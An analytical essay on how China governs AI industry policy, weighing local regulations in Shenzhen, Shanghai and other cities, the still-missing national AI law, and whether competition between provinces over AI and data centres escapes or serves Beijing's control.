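Central agencies wrote their AI rules for different purposes. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, and generative AI took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, all the AI-specific rules require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *人工智能月刊*, a July 2026 bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that new central rules on human-like AI services had come into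 force and that the Cyberspace Administration had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign.

The division is not absolute, since the two cities ban some uses of AI and Beijing also promotes the industry. Shanghai's regulations commit the city to a national project that moves computing work from eastern to western China. The division is clearer for the power to keep a product off the market. Shenzhen can offer a chatbot company data, land and a place to test its product, but nothing in its regulations exempts the company from a central security assessment. On synthetic media, Shanghai simply forbids whatever the state forbids. The cities left control of online content to Beijing, as one would expect if they can choose how to develop AI but not the limits on it.

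Wu argues instead that AI regulation in China is fragmenting and that technology companies are becoming a third regulatory force beside central and local governments. In his account, localities use their discretion to protect their own firms, and companies exploit the differences between places. He calls this "techno-federalism". He accepts that Beijing has the authority to suspend, amend or spread any local experiment, but thinks it has lacked the capacity to regulate localities effectively.

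Wu relies mainly on action plans and two court cases to show how cities differ on AI software. Shenzhen's 2025 plan stresses bringing AI to market quickly, while the city of Beijing's 2024 plan gives more weight to public services and security. Wu concludes that companies in the two cities often work under "vastly different regulatory standards", but the plans show different priorities rather than different rules.

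The court cases are about copyright. In 2020 a Shenzhen court protected an article written by Tencent's text bot and gave the rights to Tencent, a local company. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave the rights in an AI-generated image to the user rather than the model's developer. Wu considers the reasoning in the two rulings incompatible. The outcomes are easier to reconcile, because Tencent both owned the bot and used it to publish, so the Shenzhen court did not have to choose between a developer and a separate user. The lack of guidance from China's highest court leaves companies uncertain, but two rulings are not enough to show that courts favour local firms in AI cases.

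The 2022 regulations only partly support Wu's argument. A company working in both Shenzhen and Shanghai would meet similar definitions, similar tiers and largely the same bans. The ethics bodies, the duty to explain algorithms and the treatment of minor offences differ, but these differences would not force the company to build a different product for each city. Shanghai also promised to work with its neighbours towards mutual recognition of technical standards and test data, which would reduce fragmentation. The regulations give stronger support to Wu's point about the influence of industry. Shenzhen's lawmakers said that companies and trade associations had asked for the statistical system, and both cities give industry bodies a part in writing standards.

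### Local laws since 2022 and the missing national law

For several years few places followed with laws of their own, and some that did chose narrower subjects that built on local economic strengths. Hangzhou passed a law to promote embodied AI robots, which act in the physical world, on 29 December 2025, according to the city government's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics* (2025). The law took effect on 1 May 2026. Hangzhou is home to the robot maker Unitree, and by the city's own figures its firms hold over half of China's market for humanoid robots. Chongqing, a car-making centre, has a regulation on connected and self-driving vehicles that came into force on 1 November 2026, according to CQNews' *《重庆市智能网联汽车发展促进条例》11月1日起施行* (2026).

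Local governments are now preparing broader laws. On 29 July 2026, Jiangsu's legislature reviewed a draft law on the AI industry. The drafters had no national AI law to follow and drew on Shanghai and Shenzhen to define the industry, according to the provincial newspaper Xinhua Daily (*“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规*, 2026). Hangzhou published its own draft that month. Xiamen, a special economic zone like Shenzhen, held a first reading on 26 August, where a local official said the bill would turn national strategy into arrangements that suit the city's industries (*厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审*, Xiamen Daily, 2026). The city of Beijing also planned an AI industry regulation for 2026 (*In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations*, GMT8 Press, 2026).

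Chengdu chose to issue its AI measures, in force since 1 September 2026, as a city government rule, which is a weaker instrument than a regulation passed by the city's people's congress. In *全国首个人工智能地方政府规章* (2026), an official told Science and Technology Daily that a rule is easier to amend as the technology changes, and that the city could seek to turn it into a regulation after two years. Ideas are clearly spreading from city to city and province to province, but Heilmann's model requires a further step, in which national leaders choose an experiment and extend it to the country.

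A national AI law would be the obvious occasion for that step, but China still had none in early November 2026, the business magazine Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In 2025 it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting innovation and supervising risks but sets no detailed duties for companies. At its session ending on 6 November 2026, the legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed several laws, none of them on AI (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

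Three days earlier, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, had promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. He said the government would first sum up the country's experience in governing AI. If the drafters adopt the risk tiers or product trials that Shenzhen and Shanghai wrote into law in 2022, that will be a clear case of a local experiment becoming national AI policy.

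## Is competition between provinces a failure of control or a method of it?

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that provinces were all competing in the same new industries, with new projects always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles (mainly electric and plug-in hybrid cars). He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" He was speaking at the Central Urban Work Conference, a Party meeting on city policy and the first of its kind in ten years.

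The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, put the remark on its front page. State media seldom print Xi speaking so bluntly, according to *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in Free Malaysia Today. Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development* (2025), left the remark out. In the version of the speech that the Party magazine Qiushi (2026) published the following January, Xi told cities to build on their own resources and avoid "homogeneous competition".

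The remark is an imperfect test of who directs the provinces, because Xi asked a question rather than giving an order, and he named no province, project or deadline. He had said something similar in March 2024, when he told local governments to choose emerging industries that suited their conditions and to avoid "industry bubbles". He had to raise the matter again, which suggests that the earlier warning had little effect.

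### Why provinces crowd into the same industries

A province that attracts an AI company gains jobs, tax revenue and an achievement its leaders can report to their superiors. Because a neighbour may offer the company more, each province has a reason to pay subsidies, even if all would be better off paying less. Some also put up barriers against companies from elsewhere, which keeps weak local firms in business. Qiushi criticised both practices in the month of Xi's speech, along with "blind" investment in key industries.

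The province gets most of the benefit, while the harm is spread across the whole country. Too many factories push prices down everywhere, local governments run up debt, and surplus exports cause trade disputes. These problems can last a long time. The number of electric-vehicle makers began to fall only in 2024, and a year later the industry was still using less than half of its capacity.

In AI, local governments compete partly through vouchers that cover some of a company's bill for renting computing power. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, describes these vouchers, which typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost, as bottom-up incentives. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an ordinary voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million.

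Beijing had encouraged and helped to pay for the competition that Xi complained about. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) promoted the vouchers in December 2023, before many cities adopted them. The 60-billion-yuan national AI investment fund also has matching requirements, so a province that wants central money usually has to commit its own.

### What Beijing did next

On 1 August 2025 the NDRC promised a single set of rules on what local governments may and may not do to attract investment, as reported in Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out ‘Involution’ and Unfair Competition* (2025). "Involution" is the Chinese term for competition that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone.

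Later that month, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), to every provincial government. It wanted uptake of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and it promised to improve the national layout of computing power. Three days after the policy's release, the NDRC official Zhang Kailin said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", Fortune (2025) reported. At the same briefing, according to the South China Morning Post, the NDRC said it would keep issuing AI vouchers.

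These messages conflict less than they seem to. "AI Plus" is mostly about using AI in factories, farms, clinics and government offices, which a province can do without its own model developers or large data centres. Xi had asked whether every province should build an AI *industry*, so a province could satisfy both by buying AI from elsewhere. But officials can present almost any AI project as part of "AI Plus", which makes it hard to say when a province is disobeying.

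Some later measures were more specific. In November 2025, investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025) relayed a report that Beijing had barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres. One project in the north-west that was meant to use Nvidia chips was already on hold.

*Keeping up with the provinces* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, reports that by July 2026 Beijing was also clamping down hard on local subsidies and tax breaks for investors. Trivium found provinces competing instead by offering cheap renewable electricity and sites where companies can test products. If so, there was a real change in how provinces compete, but the competition did not end.

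Trivium also reported rumours of new limits on data centres. Local governments would no longer be allowed to build small ones, below 300 million yuan, 1,000 racks and 2,500 kilowatts. Larger ones would need advance approval, and the very largest could be built only in designated areas. These limits would address duplicated investment much more directly than Xi's question did, but they remained unconfirmed. At the end of July the NDRC again promised to reduce waste in computing, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).

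### Did provinces drop AI, specialise or relabel?

All 31 provinces had published development plans for 2026–2030 by late May 2026, according to CGTN's *Mirroring national priorities, China's 31 provincial regions unveil 2026-2030 development blueprints* (2026). Every plan includes AI. Trivium sees more agreement on priority industries than China has had in decades. China Briefing's *China's Priority Industries by Province* finds that most provinces want to develop AI themselves and only a minority concentrate on applying it.

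The plans differ more on which part of AI to pursue. According to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), 27 provinces plan to build high-quality datasets, 23 to strengthen or improve computing infrastructure, and 17 to work on models and algorithms. Only nine support general-purpose models alongside specialised ones. Some niches are very local, such as Ningxia's datasets on wine and on Chinese–Arabic translation. Still, many provinces plan to work on computing, an industry that Xi had mentioned by name.

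Provinces therefore didn't drop AI as a priority. It is unknown whether they dropped individual projects, because the counts cover only plans and nobody seems to have compared project lists from before and after July 2025. Provinces did present themselves as more specialised, but many of the specialisms predate Xi's complaint. Guizhou now advertises low-cost computing and Inner Mongolia advertises "green" computing, but both were already hubs in Eastern Data, Western Computing, the national project that has moved computing work westward since 2022. Some of the new specialisation may be relabelling of the kind Zeng suspected after 2017.

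It is also unclear who chose these specialisms. The American Affairs essay says that provinces found their roles without instructions from Beijing, because their resources made some choices natural, but earlier it says that central planning "forces" western provinces such as Guizhou to specialise. Resources and central planning probably both mattered. Guizhou had hydropower and a cool climate, and Beijing's programme helped bring it customers from the coast.

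Construction of data centres has continued. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, describes a nationwide scramble for them in which some large cities are losing projects to towns and counties. *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that high local debt has not stopped the expansion in Guizhou, and that researchers see limited economic benefits for residents. *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (CNA, November 2026) reports that data centres are replacing potato farms in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Building in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia is consistent with central policy, because Beijing wants computing power there.

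Carbon Brief's *What do China's provincial five-year plans say about climate and energy* finds that more than 20 provinces still intend to develop new-energy vehicles, although the central government has been issuing directives against overcapacity.

### How much computing power is idle?

Official figures suggest that demand has kept up reasonably well. China's AI computing capacity rose by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, to 2,185 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Xinhua, citing MIIT, put the utilisation rate of all computing facilities at 71.4 per cent.

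If that rate also holds for AI computing, about 625 EFLOPS still stood idle, nearly four-fifths of the total capacity a year earlier. Xinhua doesn't explain how MIIT measured utilisation. If MIIT counted rented machines as used, the rate could overstate actual use, because customers may barely use the machines they rent.

State media also have an interest in showing coordination. Xinhua opens by calling the industry "locally tailored but nationally coordinated", and its main expert works at a research centre under the NDRC, the agency responsible for preventing duplication. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim for "global AI competitiveness" in their plans. Xinhua presents this as leadership, but it could equally be rivalry. Xinhua also praises a computing centre in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei with few research institutions. The centre has less than 0.01% of national AI capacity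 and looks rather like the sort of project Xi was questioning.

Independent reports are more pessimistic, but there are few of them. BTW Media, a trade site, reports that many data centres run at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity and that developers cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. The report is undated, but its count of more than 7,000 approved centres matches that in Table.Media's *Data centers* (2025), published in July, so its figures are probably about a year older than Xinhua's. There seems to be no independent national figure for 2026.

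The two utilisation figures could both be right, since one is a national average and the other describes "many" centres. Suppose large centres hold 80 per cent of capacity and run at 83 per cent, while small ones hold the rest and run at 25 per cent. The average is then

0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 25% = 71.4%

In that case a healthy national rate would hide many nearly empty local centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology itself has treated overcapacity as a problem. Its aims for individual data centres include reducing it, according to the translator's note to the ministry's *Organizing and Launching the Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign*.

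### Competition that Beijing cannot restrain

In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) argues that market forces drive China's AI industry as much as the state does, and that Beijing can't fully control the resulting competition. He says provinces finance rival AI companies, sometimes ones based in other provinces, to take credit for the next DeepSeek. All 31 provinces kept AI in their plans after Xi's two warnings, which supports his case. Trivium China (2026) also noted in May that Beijing had repeatedly cautioned local officials against building too many low-quality data centres, yet provinces were still planning large expansions.

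Some of Lin's evidence is weaker than it looks. He writes that more than 30 provincial governments are backing their own champions, but the American Affairs essay he cites discusses only a handful of places in detail and treats their competition as part of how Beijing carries out its priorities. A province that invests in a company elsewhere is also doing the opposite of local protection. More importantly, Beijing told provinces to avoid copying one another while paying them to promote AI. It never told them to leave the field, so the fact that they all stayed doesn't show that Beijing tried to stop them and failed.

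Lin's view would be harder to defend if provinces gave up something valuable after a specific order. The retreat from cash subsidies that Trivium describes may be such a case, although indebted local governments had their own reasons to spend less. Lin's argument would gain support if county governments kept building small data centres after Beijing had confirmed a ban.

### Competition that Beijing uses

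The opposite view is that Beijing lets provinces compete because it doesn't know in advance which companies or methods will succeed, and it accepts the waste involved in finding out. The vouchers are the best evidence for this, since central officials encouraged them and cities then outbid one another. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) likewise finds that local governments use financial support more than commands to bring AI companies into line with central goals. If so, the subsidies that cause duplication are also one of Beijing's main tools of control.

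Results alone can't show whether Beijing uses competition between provinces as a method of control. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, see both competitive high-tech industries and "destructive competition among sub-national governments" in China. If every success is taken as proof that the method works and every failure as a loss Beijing had accepted in advance, no outcome could count against the theory. DeepSeek is doubtful evidence for it anyway. The Daily Star's *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* describes the company as an upstart that emerged unexpectedly, which is an argument for leaving companies alone rather than subsidising them. The same commentary points out that central planning also wastes money, citing failed state-backed chipmakers such as Wuhan Hongxin.

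The theory that provincial competition is a method of control can be tested by what happens to the losers. Competition finds winners only if weak companies close and their engineers and capital move to better ones. When provinces protect failing firms for years against Beijing's wishes, that is evidence against the theory. The car industry fits it poorly so far. In AI, the cancelled data centres could be a sign that competition is eliminating weak projects, but the reason for the cancellations is unclear.

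Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes a related idea, "managed pluralism". The state provides energy, computing sites, chips and trained people, then invites companies to compete. Yu sums this up with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The idea fits Eastern Data, Western Computing well and explains how firm central planning and fierce competition can coexist. It is less helpful in explaining who manages the provinces, which compete with one another while also helping to provide these resources. It would count against the idea if provinces routinely built outside the framework Beijing had set, or if Beijing chose a single national champion and closed the contest to others.

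### Has the security agenda tightened control?

Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that the answer depends on the technology and the period. Local governments had wide discretion while Chinese companies could buy what they needed abroad. National security was already prominent in the 2017 national plan, but US restrictions on exports of advanced chips led central planners to treat AI even more as a security matter. From 2022 they took more control. Bartley calls the result a hybrid, in which localities still compete where growth is the main concern, but Beijing insists that they align with its priorities in strategic technologies such as chips and advanced computing.

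His evidence for the turning point is weak. One of the two documents he cites for the change after 2022 is a data-centre plan MIIT issued in 2021. He also counts Xi's 2025 criticism as part of the clampdown, but Xi would have had less to criticise if Beijing had brought localities under control three years earlier. Local legislatures have also since been drafting more AI laws.

Later events fit Bartley's account better. The ban on foreign chips is the only central order since July 2025 that a report links to a halted AI project, and it concerns the technology where Bartley expects the most control. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reports that Beijing was also drafting a five-year plan for a national data-centre network with 80 per cent Chinese technology. This evidence is limited to one suspended project and one draft plan. Bartley's hybrid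 account would be wrong if state-funded data centres kept installing Nvidia chips without permission, or if Beijing controlled local spending on tourism apps as closely as it controls chips.
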